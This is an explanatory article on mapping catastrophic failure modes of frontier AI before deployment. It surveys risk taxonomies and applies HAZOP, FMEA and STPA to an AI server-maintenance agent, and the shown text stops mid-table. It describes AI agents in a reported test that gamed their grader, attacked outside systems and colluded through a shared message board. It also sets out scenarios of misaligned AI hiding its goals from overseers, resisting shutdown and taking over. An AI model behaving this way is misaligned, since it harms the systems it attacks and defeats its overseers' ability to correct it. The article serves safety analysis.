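# Mapping how advanced AI could fail before it is deployed

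## What is failure-mode mapping, and who proposes it?

Failure-mode mapping is the attempt to work out, before anyone deploys an advanced AI system, how it could cause a catastrophe and what could prevent one. A failure mode is one distinct way a system, or the people and organisations around it, can go wrong. A failure map is an organised account of failure modes, their causes, the paths from them to harm and the barriers on each path. Engineers have long done similar work on weapons, aircraft and nuclear reactors. In AI, most interest is in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

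The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 supplies an example. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears a larger version. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. With some links filled in for illustration, the path might run like this:

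| Step | What could break the link |
|---|---|
| A developer rewards agents for high scores, and they learn to chase the score instead of doing the task. | Reviewers find the loopholes in the tasks and the grading before training starts. |
| In a test, the agents attack the grader and outside systems. | The test environment has no route to the internet. |
| The agents take over outside computers and keep running there. | Monitoring alerts staff who have the authority to halt the run at once. |
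| The botnet grows faster than defenders can clean the machines. | Network operators share warnings and patch the flaws that the agents use. |
| Hospitals, utilities and payment systems lose their connections. | Essential services can work offline. |

The hazard here is the agents' tendency to chase a score by any available means. A hazard is a condition or property that can cause harm in the wrong circumstances, and this one might do nothing in a model without tools or a network connection. The failure mode is the attack on systems outside the task. The risk scenario is the whole chain from that hazard to that concrete harm. AI researchers also use the term "threat model" for an account of who or what causes a harm and how. In the table, the agents themselves cause it. If a criminal gang used a similar model, the threat model would be different, though the last two steps would look much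 the same. A barrier is anything that can break a link in the chain, whether software, a rule or a person who can shut the system down.

### What a map adds to a list or a test

Someone who maps a failure, rather than just listing "rogue agents build a botnet" as a worry, has to specify causes, links, barriers and evidence, so other people can disagree with one part of the map. The second step in the table has already happened, but the fourth rests on Amodei's forecast, and a sceptic who expects network defenders to win can reject it without disputing the earlier steps. Laying out the barriers also helps people set priorities. Cutting a test environment off from the internet blocks this path and many others, while offline backups in hospitals only reduce the harm at the end of this one.

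A test of a finished model shows only how that model behaved under the conditions of the test. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 collection of open problems from the company's alignment researchers, acknowledges that its measurements focused on "relatively surface-level properties", although future systems will work in circumstances that nobody can anticipate. The researchers describe three reasons to believe that a system will not cause a catastrophe: it may lack the necessary abilities, it may be well enough aligned not to use them that way, or the safeguards around it may be strong enough to hold even if it tried. In 2025 they relied mainly on the first reason, which becomes weaker as models become more capable. A good test result can support any of the three, but someone still has to work out which one safety depends on for a given path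 to failure.

### Before which deployment?

A developer first trains a model, adjusting it by rewarding or correcting what it produces. The company's own staff then use the model for real work, which is called internal deployment. External deployment comes later, when customers get access. Risk can begin before the public launch. Blanchette and Vaast (2026) point out in *Cyber attacks?* that in the 2026 incidents, agents breached outside systems during safety tests, which are supposed to catch problems before a launch.

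Using a model inside the company that built it carries its own risks. Amodei says the field is now speeding up mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A model doing that work may handle its successor's code, data and training, a level of access few customers would give it. If the company finishes its failure map just before launch, the model may already have done its most sensitive work. "Before deployment" therefore has to mean before internal use, and some of the analysis has to start earlier. Amodei wants outside evaluators to examine training pipelines as well as completed models.

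### The argument from irreversibility

The case for doing all this in advance has a simple structure:

1. Some failures of advanced AI may be irreversible. Human extinction is the extreme case. A permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is another.
2. Trial and error works by letting a failure happen, learning from it and repairing the damage. Nobody can do that with an irreversible failure.
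3. People must therefore find such failures before the first one occurs, and the means they have are analysis and experiments on weaker systems.
4. So developers should map these failures before they build and use systems strong enough to cause them.

People disagree widely about how likely the first premise is to matter. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say in *The Problem* that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, putting the risk at 10% within 20 years on one occasion and at more than 50% on another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the odds aren't fixed and the right choices can make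 the risks very small. The argument holds up fairly well despite this disagreement, because it needs only a possibility serious enough to justify the effort of looking.

The third step is less certain because it assumes that studying a weaker system can teach us about a stronger one. Amodei's own view of that assumption has changed. Looking back at the 2023 calls for a pause, Amodei compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in the same essay. If that is right, the experiments became worth doing only recently, and a further jump in ability could make today's results as uninformative as the old ones.

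Critics also object to anticipation itself. They say it feeds hype, diverts attention from harms that AI is already doing, and rests on predictions that can be expected to turn out false. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* responds to these objections by limiting anticipation to a defined horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society. The essay then asks whether transformative AI lies within that horizon. This open question is a problem for the irreversibility argument, because the failures that most need finding in advance may be the furthest from what people now understand.

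The conclusion also includes no claim that a map will be enough. Bensinger and colleagues start from much the same first premise and call for an aggressive policy response.

### Precedents in weapons and reactors

In 1949 the United States armed forces issued a written procedure for working out how each part of a design could fail and what the effect would be. The practice also made economic sense. A later report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, when changes are still cheap.

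Nuclear weapons had by then already raised the question in its irreversible form. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, scientists on the bomb project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis at Los Alamos in August 1946. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses, so the physicists compared the two rates across a range of temperatures:

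energy produced by fusion ≥ energy lost to radiation

The most likely fuel was nitrogen. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse with one another, so the three assumed a rate close to the highest that the size of the nuclei would permit. Wherever else they were unsure, they also exaggerated the danger. According to their summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, energy losses always exceeded gains, and only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach the temperatures at which the two came closest. Even then, hot electrons would pass energy to light and quench the reaction. The physicists still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also noted that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate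 the air worldwide.

Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, later reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that the tests would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no risk estimate in the physicists' report, and no result from which one could be derived. The physicists had argued that catastrophe could not happen in a particular way, but they did not estimate the probability that their argument contained a mistake.

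Eight years later the same laboratory made a mistake of that kind. The fuel of the Castle Bravo bomb was 40% lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of whether a court could halt a particle collider on safety grounds, recounts that the Los Alamos model left out the lithium-7 reaction. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted five. Exaggerating every known uncertainty, as the 1946 analysis did, does not protect against a reaction missing from the model.

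Critics of the nuclear power industry make a similar complaint. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reports Downer and Ramana's view that experts usually underestimate the risk of catastrophic accidents because reactors tend to fail for reasons nobody anticipated. Some designs have a claimed failure rate of one per million reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of even one such failure in the world's roughly 15,000 reactor-years of operation would be about 1.5%, but there has been more than one.

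### From speculation about AI to X-risk analysis

Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe how thinking about AI catastrophe began with conjecture, including I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. In the 2000s, researchers started to treat future AI as an agent that maximises a numerical measure of success, called its utility, and to derive from this what could go wrong.

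Researchers in this tradition later identified a failure mode by analysis alone, without needing a dangerous machine to study. If such an agent has an off switch, someone has to decide how much utility it gets when people press it. If the value is too low, the agent has a reason to resist, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to make people press the switch. According to Burden et al.'s account of work by Soares and colleagues, a value that makes the agent indifferent gives it an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The derivation assumes that the agent is a utility maximiser, however, and Burden et al. doubt that every generally intelligent system must be one. After about 2014, advances in machine learning gave researchers real systems to experiment on.

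Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought the vocabulary of safety engineering to these concerns. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They complained that research on AI safety relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis", and offered this decomposition:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

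A chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous substances (hazard), standing far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The multiplication sign only shows that these factors interact and isn't meant for calculating with numbers. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is then infinite. This doesn't help rank dangers, because the risk from every existential hazard comes out infinite.

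Their other measure is more useful for that purpose. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* "nines" of reliability, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten. A civilisation with a 99% chance of avoiding permanent catastrophe each year lasts about a century on average, and one more nine extends that to about a thousand years. For ordinary risks, more reliability eventually stops being worth pursuing. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this never happens for permanent failures, which "cannot be tolerated even once". They admit that the arithmetic is simplistic. It assumes a constant yearly risk, which is implausible for a technology that changes every few months.

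The practical part of the paper is a sheet of fifteen questions that researchers answer about their own work. Researchers name the hazards or failure modes the work addresses, describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, say whether competition would push developers to abandon it, and give one way it might make matters worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in several sample sheets, including one on adversarial training, which hardens a neural network by training it on inputs altered to fool it. They credit the method with making it harder for an AI system to game a faulty objective, but count competitive pressure against it because it raises training costs and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Because researchers use the sheet to judge their own papers, it is not a procedure for approving AI systems.

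Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against relying on failure modes alone. Tracing an accident back to a root cause produces a simple chain of events that leaves out feedback loops, deadlines, tired operators who ignore alarms, and managers who reward speed. The botnet table has this defect because it includes a test environment that should have no route to the internet but doesn't explain why a company in a hurry might have left one open.

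### The proposals of 2026

Calls for this kind of work multiplied in 2026. In January, Amodei (2026) set out "to map out the risks" of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* and to begin a plan against them, and by November Amodei had put risk assessment first among five proposed principles for legislation. In August, Carpenter (2026) pointed out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposed the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. In September, Blanchette and Vaast called for structured anticipatory thinking about unlikely but high-impact failures, instead of patching each fault after it appears.

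These proposals are related, but no single organisation runs them as one programme, and their purposes differ. Carpenter's exercise would need scenarios specific enough to price. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to steer researchers toward useful problems, and Anthropic's researchers called their own list a "tasting menu" and said they had not tried to make it complete. Amodei wants development to continue at a slower pace while the risk work catches up, whereas Bensinger and colleagues think the danger is already clear enough to act on.

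## What catastrophic failures do the existing maps contain?

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They found that researchers, officials and companies use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, so some of the disagreement between these maps is only about terminology. The rest arises because authors sort risks by different criteria and hold different beliefs about AI.

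### What each catalogue sorts on

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts AI systems by when and how they become dangerous. The danger can arise before or after deployment, and its cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings or changes the system makes to itself, which gives eight categories. Deliberate acts before deployment include sabotage by a programmer, or even a janitor, during development. Deliberate acts after deployment include a hacker flipping a sign in a medical system's goal so that it tries to maximise cancer cases. Yampolskiy considers deliberate malice the most dangerous cause because a malicious designer can build in all the other defects too. This argument is about how bad such a system could be, not how likely anyone is to build one.

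Yampolskiy's scheme works best when a system's creators share a single intention. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, point out that no such intention may exist when several systems with different purposes interact. They sort harms to whole societies by who is accountable, using a series of questions:

1. Did one unified group create the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
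2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a government? If not, "criminal weaponization", and if so, "state weaponization".

Every harm fits exactly one of the six types. Critch and Russell admit that covering every harm proves little by itself, because sorting disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number would do the same. They defend their questions as a guide to where new risks may appear and which policies might help.

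Critch's later paper with Jacob Tsimerman, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts cases by who intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or an AI. The paper classes a catastrophe as intentional if it grew out of an intent to kill anyone, so a limited war that escalates to extinction counts as intentional even if no government wanted that outcome.

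*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides these risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It describes their causes as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively. This list looks much like Yampolskiy's, except that "environmental" here refers to competition between companies and between states. Yampolskiy's examples of environmental causes are cosmic rays that corrupt a system's memory and AI programs hidden in signals from aliens.

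Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify risks by remedy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They plan for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their categories are misuse (the user is the adversary), misalignment (the AI is the adversary), mistakes (the AI doesn't realise it is causing harm) and structural risks (no single person or system is at fault). They say these categories overlap and don't cover every risk, and their plan addresses only misuse and misalignment.

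The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out the MIT repository's two classifications. The causal one records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The other sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to the welfare of AI systems. The first version, from August 2024, held about 770 categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), and the collection has more than doubled since. MIT Sloan reports that 65% of the risks in that version arose after deployment and only 10% before. Those percentages reflect what people had written about, which is a poor guide to where danger lies, since the breaches of 2026 happened during testing.

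Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates six risks on seven scales. They cover intent, competency (whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing), the entity responsible, the number of agents, whether the causes are linear or involve feedback, whether harm reaches outsiders, and whether the harm is direct or indirect. Chin rates the reach of weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, which doesn't seem to fit a pandemic. Biological and cyber attacks differ on only one of the seven scales. Chin's second method distinguishes them better, using a flowchart for each risk to show the steps from a hazard to an event to a consequence.

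Five such chains recur across the catalogues.

### A misaligned system gains power

This chain starts when training gives a capable system a goal that its developers did not intend. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two ideas that the rest of the argument usually relies on. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily have a better one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals share useful intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might kill people, without malice, so that they cannot switch it off.

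Before a takeover, the system must also be able to plan over long periods. It must work out that its overseers would correct it if they understood its goal, and then behave well until they can no longer correct it. Yampolskiy imagines such a system passing every relevant test for years. Finally, it has to defeat every attempt to stop it. *Paths to failure*, a 2023 map by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues from a project at the AI Safety Camp, argues that this doesn't require superintelligence. An AI might succeed if it was good enough at hacking, or at manipulating people and keeping them from coordinating.

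Chin complains that arguments for a sudden takeover rarely describe how an AI would physically cause a catastrophe, and instead treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. To supply that description, Chin has to borrow a fictional story in which the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones.

The most disputed link, though, is the earlier assumption that a trained system will pursue one goal consistently enough to seek resources. This doesn't follow from the fact that resources are useful for almost any goal. Burden et al.'s doubt that every intelligent system must be a utility maximiser applies here. Researchers have since tried to produce power-seeking and deception in the laboratory, and the MTAIR model was built to estimate the probability of steps of this kind.

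### Someone uses AI for a biological or cyber attack

This failure starts with a person or group that wants to cause mass harm and can get a capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues open with a group that had this aim, the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. In the biological version, the attacker uses AI to help design a pathogen, then produces and releases it, and the disease spreads faster than health authorities can respond.

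Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the risk rises in proportion to that number. The reasoning can be put in a line of algebra. If *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and each independently has a small chance *p* of doing so in a given year, then:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *Np* (when *Np* is small)

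If *p* were one in ten million, an invented figure, the yearly chance with 30,000 able people would be 0.3%. If AI gave the same ability to a hundred times as many people, the chance would be about 26%.

The calculation assumes that AI supplies whatever the newcomers lack, and experts dispute this step. Chin cites one review that found little support for the claim that publicly available language models significantly increase biological risk, and another study that found recent models could give motivated attackers significant guidance. Both predate the models of 2026. Attackers also need more than knowledge. Whoever sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment as well as expertise.

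A cyber attack needs no laboratory, and Chin notes that AI agents could in theory carry one out without human involvement. The debate is about whether a successful attack would cause a catastrophe, since the harm depends on what the attackers hit. The Stuxnet worm reportedly wrecked 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but the damage was nowhere near a global catastrophe. To cause one, an attacker would have to disable many essential services at once and keep them down.

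### Groups of agents fail together

When many automated systems react to one another, they can do damage faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, one very large sell order set off a wave of selling by high-frequency trading programs. In less than half an hour, US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded. Critch and Russell use this "flash crash" as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible.

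Critch and Tsimerman imagine a military equivalent in which governments program fleets of drones to attack whenever an opponent crosses a certain line. Each counterattack crosses another line and triggers a larger response, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak at home.

Agents can also cause failures by cooperating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, each running in a separate test environment, set up a message board and used it to help one another cheat. One agent worked out how to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of agents were using the method. Separating the agents gave little protection once they had a shared channel, because one agent's discovery could spread to all of them.

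It is an open question whether a disturbance like this grows into a catastrophe or dies out. The market recovered quickly in 2010. Critch and Russell credit people with reversing the damage, but warn that people may not always be able to do so as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

### Competition wears down safeguards

A developer that believes a rival is close behind may shorten its tests, delay security work or ignore employees who raise concerns. It then deploys an unsafe model, leaks it by accident or has it stolen. The harm itself comes through one of the other chains, in which an attacker exploits the model or the model pursues its own aims. Competition is therefore seldom the last cause before the harm, and a map organised by type of harm can easily leave it out.

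Hendrycks and colleagues treat the AI race and the organisations developing AI as separate sources of risk, because disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle can come from poor safety culture as well as from rivalry. Critch and Russell illustrate indifference with a story in which a company's automated testing system learns to win users by making them cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable product. An outside audit then finds no fault because nobody can understand the system.

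A race between states could end in war before either side finishes the AI it is racing to build. Chin's chain for this case gives little detail in the middle, where the entry for the event that starts the war reads "Could be triggered by any event".

Shah and colleagues are fairly confident that ordinary safety practice can prevent such accidents. They argue that standard engineering methods have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for mistakes by AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues title one section "Accidents Are Hard to Avoid", and Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that in complex and tightly connected systems, small faults will sometimes combine into disasters even when every part seems to work as intended.

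The two camps are partly discussing different failures. Shah and colleagues have in mind an AI agent that overloads a power line, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues worry about an organisation that misses warnings. Evidence from 2026 supports the second concern. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that the company later acknowledged that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

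### People lose influence without a decisive event

The philosopher Toby Ord understands an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, so his definition excludes a slow decline. Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of sudden disaster the decisive hypothesis and adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the stages Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, a disturbance starts, spreads through connected systems, grows as they feed back on one another, and pushes the whole system past a threshold.

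Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have assembled household devices into botnets that attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but all of them together could cause it to collapse under a shock it would otherwise have survived.

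*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a decline that could happen without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance. In this scenario, as AI systems outperform people in more fields, employers need fewer workers and managers hand over more decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and governments can run effectively with little participation by citizens. Institutions gradually stop serving human interests because they no longer depend on humans.

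Critch and Russell's "production web" is a concrete example of the economic part. Companies that automate can work and negotiate faster, so those that keep human staff fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without human input. They eventually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By then people rely on these firms for basic needs and cannot agree on when or how to shut them down.

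Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people probably wouldn't let this happen. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Kasirzadeh does mention resistance to surveillance, but only as something that provokes governments into more surveillance. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

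This is a strong objection to any forecast that people will drift into powerlessness. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they could, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for regulation and international coordination to prevent it. Opposition also doesn't guarantee safety, because it could come too late or the conflict could itself cause a disaster.

### One incident in three catalogues

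The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shows how much the choice of catalogue matters. During a cybersecurity test, agents found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems. They then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get it to accept those answers.

| Catalogue | Where the incident fits | What becomes visible | What drops out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
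| Yampolskiy | Before deployment, by mistake | The danger arose during development, before the main model had any customers. | The agents' cooperation. Yampolskiy mentions dangerous groups of individually safe AIs only in the cell for self-improving systems after deployment. |
| Critch and Russell | "Bigger than expected", the type that includes laboratory leaks | One company was accountable, and its containment failed. | The agents' reasons for attacking. The questions concern only what people expected and intended. |
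| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Caused by an AI, intentional, before deployment; listed under both conflicting goals and multi-agent risks | Reward hacking, and the part that cooperation played. | The order of events, and the monitoring that failed to raise an alarm in time. |

Even these placements are debatable. Critch and Russell's questions apply only to harm on the scale of a society, so strictly they cover something like Amodei's botnet but not the incident. The answers also depend on what counts as "the technology". OpenAI presumably expected little impact from a research prototype inside a test, but it certainly expects its models in general to change society. If "the technology" means its models in general, the incident moves to "worse than expected" or even to "willful indifference".

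Yampolskiy's catalogue also lists the same event as a mistake, while MIT's lists it as intentional. Both labels are correct, because Yampolskiy's refers to the developer and MIT's to the agents, which attacked in pursuit of a goal. An official who searched the MIT database for unintentional harms, hoping to learn about accidents in AI laboratories, would miss this event.

None of the three maps shows how an AI could go from cheating to attacking. A flowchart like Chin's could show this, but Chin's own chain for cyber attacks involves a malicious human, and this incident did not.

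### Where the maps agree, and where their authors disagree about AI

All of these catalogues can accommodate deliberate misuse and catastrophes that no human intended, and most have a category for an AI that acts against its developers' wishes. The catalogues are not independent, though, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. According to a supplement to *The AI risk repository* (2024), an earlier version of Slattery and colleagues' paper, the MIT team adapted its causal classification from Yampolskiy's. The repository later added Chin's paper, which drew on earlier taxonomies. If the same failure is missing from all of them, adding more of them to a database won't reveal it.

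Some differences between the maps are only differences in terminology. Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" covers much of what Shah and colleagues call structural risk. The flash crash is another example. Chin classifies it as a precedent for gradual loss of control because traders took years to hand the market over to algorithms, and Critch and Russell would have no reason to disagree.

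The maps would still differ in other ways if they used the same terms. O'Connell and colleagues sort possible futures by how autonomous AI is and by whether one power dominates or many compete. They believe every combination is unstable except rule by a single misaligned AI. They argue that rivals gain from cooperating only while each has something the other lacks, and that an AI that can keep improving itself can acquire any skill its rivals have. If they are right, the production web is only a stage on the way to a takeover. Critch and Russell, however, describe it as a catastrophe in its own right, with many companies still trading at the end.

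The argument for a single winner depends on one AI pulling ahead and staying ahead. O'Connell and colleagues support it with the example of *Homo sapiens* displacing other hominids, which is suggestive but only one case. Rules for how AIs trade and interact could provide lasting protection if many AIs can coexist, but would only delay the outcome if one is bound to win.

A second real disagreement is about whether AI abilities could jump suddenly. Shah and colleagues assume that general abilities won't leap far ahead as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, but developers could test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. Shah and colleagues therefore plan to keep building and testing. O'Connell and colleagues assume that an uncontrollable AI will arrive before anyone knows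 how to give it a safe goal, and that nobody knows at what point AI becomes uncontrollable. They conclude that the only hope may be not to develop certain technologies, at least until someone can prove that the goal is safe.

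## How can failures be found before they have happened?

A catalogue lists only failures that somebody has already described. To find others, safety engineers take one system and ask a fixed set of questions about every part of it. The parts may be stages of a process, components or decisions, depending on the method, and this choice strongly affects which failures the engineers notice.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' servers. Monitoring software warns that the agent has begun creating accounts it doesn't need. The company has to decide whether to halt the agent, which would interrupt the service for every customer.

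### HAZOP: guidewords for each part of a process

The chemical company ICI laid the basis for the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in 1963, according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005). The method now has an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The University of Idaho gives the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. Choose one part of the process and write down its purpose.
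2. Choose something about that part that can vary, such as flow, temperature or pressure.
3. Combine it with a guideword, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", to get a possible deviation.
4. Work out what could cause the deviation and what it would lead to.
5. Check whether the existing protections are good enough, and suggest changes if they aren't.
6. Repeat with the other guidewords, then with the next thing that can vary, then with the next part.

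In a chemical plant, a team combining "reverse" and "flow" might ask whether a liquid could run back into a tank of something it reacts with. At the server company, the team could apply the same words to the flow of warnings from the monitor to the staff.

| Guideword | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | No warning arrives. |
| More | So many warnings arrive that staff stop reading them. |
| Less | Warnings arrive for only a few of the agent's sessions. |
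| As well as | The warning reaches the staff and also the agent. |
| Part of | The warning arrives without the records that staff need to judge it. |
| Reverse | Dangerous behaviour produces an all-clear. |
| Other than | The warning goes to a team that has no power to act. |

Someone who only asked whether the alarm was working would probably miss the last of these. But the words are just prompts, and the consultancy Primatech warns that teams who mechanically choose from a standard list of deviations will probably miss important ones.

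HAZOP also depends heavily on its first step, stating what each part is meant to do. An engineer can state a pipe's purpose in a sentence, but users give a general-purpose AI model new purposes every day. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using HAZOP in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which studied how an AI developer might lose control of agents working on its own code. They objected that HAZOP assumes clear design intent and doesn't suit a system in which one part may be working against the others. Their objection is strongest for the model itself, but the flow of warnings has a clear purpose, and a HAZOP team could examine it in an afternoon.

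### FMEA: one component at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) descends from the US military procedure of 1949. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes its steps. Analysts set the scope, list the ways each component could fail, and work out the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number". The failures with the highest numbers normally get attention first.

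Here is part of an FMEA for the server company, with invented scores:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Does not reach the engineer on duty | The agent carries on unnoticed | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Monitor | Reports harmless behaviour as dangerous | The engineer halts the agent and customers lose an afternoon's service | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 |
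| Halt command | Stops some copies of the agent but not others | The remaining copies keep working | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

The broken alarm stands out in the table. The company can address it by adding a second channel and sending a test warning every week.

The products are less helpful. The silent alarm and the false alarm both score 189, although the first could let an agent do enormous damage and the second is a nuisance. The trouble is that the scores are ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nothing in the method makes it three times as bad. Suppose that severity 9 stands for $10 billion of damage and severity 3 for $10,000, while occurrence 9 stands for one chance in ten each year and occurrence 3 for one chance in 10,000. The expected yearly damage is then:

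silent alarm: $10 billion × 1/10,000 = $1 million

false alarm: $10,000 × 1/10 = $1,000

These figures are also invented, but they are consistent with the ranks and make one failure a thousand times as harmful as the other. The method's errors are particularly bad for catastrophic risks, because a high frequency score can make up for a low severity score. Analysts can avoid this by ranking failures by severity first and using the other two scores only to break ties.

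Fixing the scores still wouldn't show how people respond to an alarm that works. Some analysts would add a row for an engineer who decides too late, but FMEA doesn't prompt them to ask why the engineer might hesitate. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to dangers that arise from how components interact.

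### STPA: who directs whom

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has been developing systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) since 2004. Its manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, where control means any instruction or limit that one person or machine imposes on another. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. A system can remain in such a state for weeks before a loss occurs, which gives people time to notice it.

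For the server company, the analysis would go like this:

1. Name the losses that nobody would accept. Customers might lose their data, or the company might lose control of its own infrastructure.
2. Name the hazards that could lead to them, such as "the agent keeps changing servers in ways that nobody authorised". Turned round, each hazard becomes a rule: the agent must not keep changing servers in such ways.
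3. Draw a diagram of who directs whom, with instructions running down and information running back up.
4. For every instruction, ask when it would be unsafe.
5. Ask why anyone would give it, or fail to give it, in that unsafe way, and write a requirement that prevents this.

The diagram for the third step contains at least these links:

| Who directs | Whom or what | Instructions | Information that comes back |
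|---|---|---|---|
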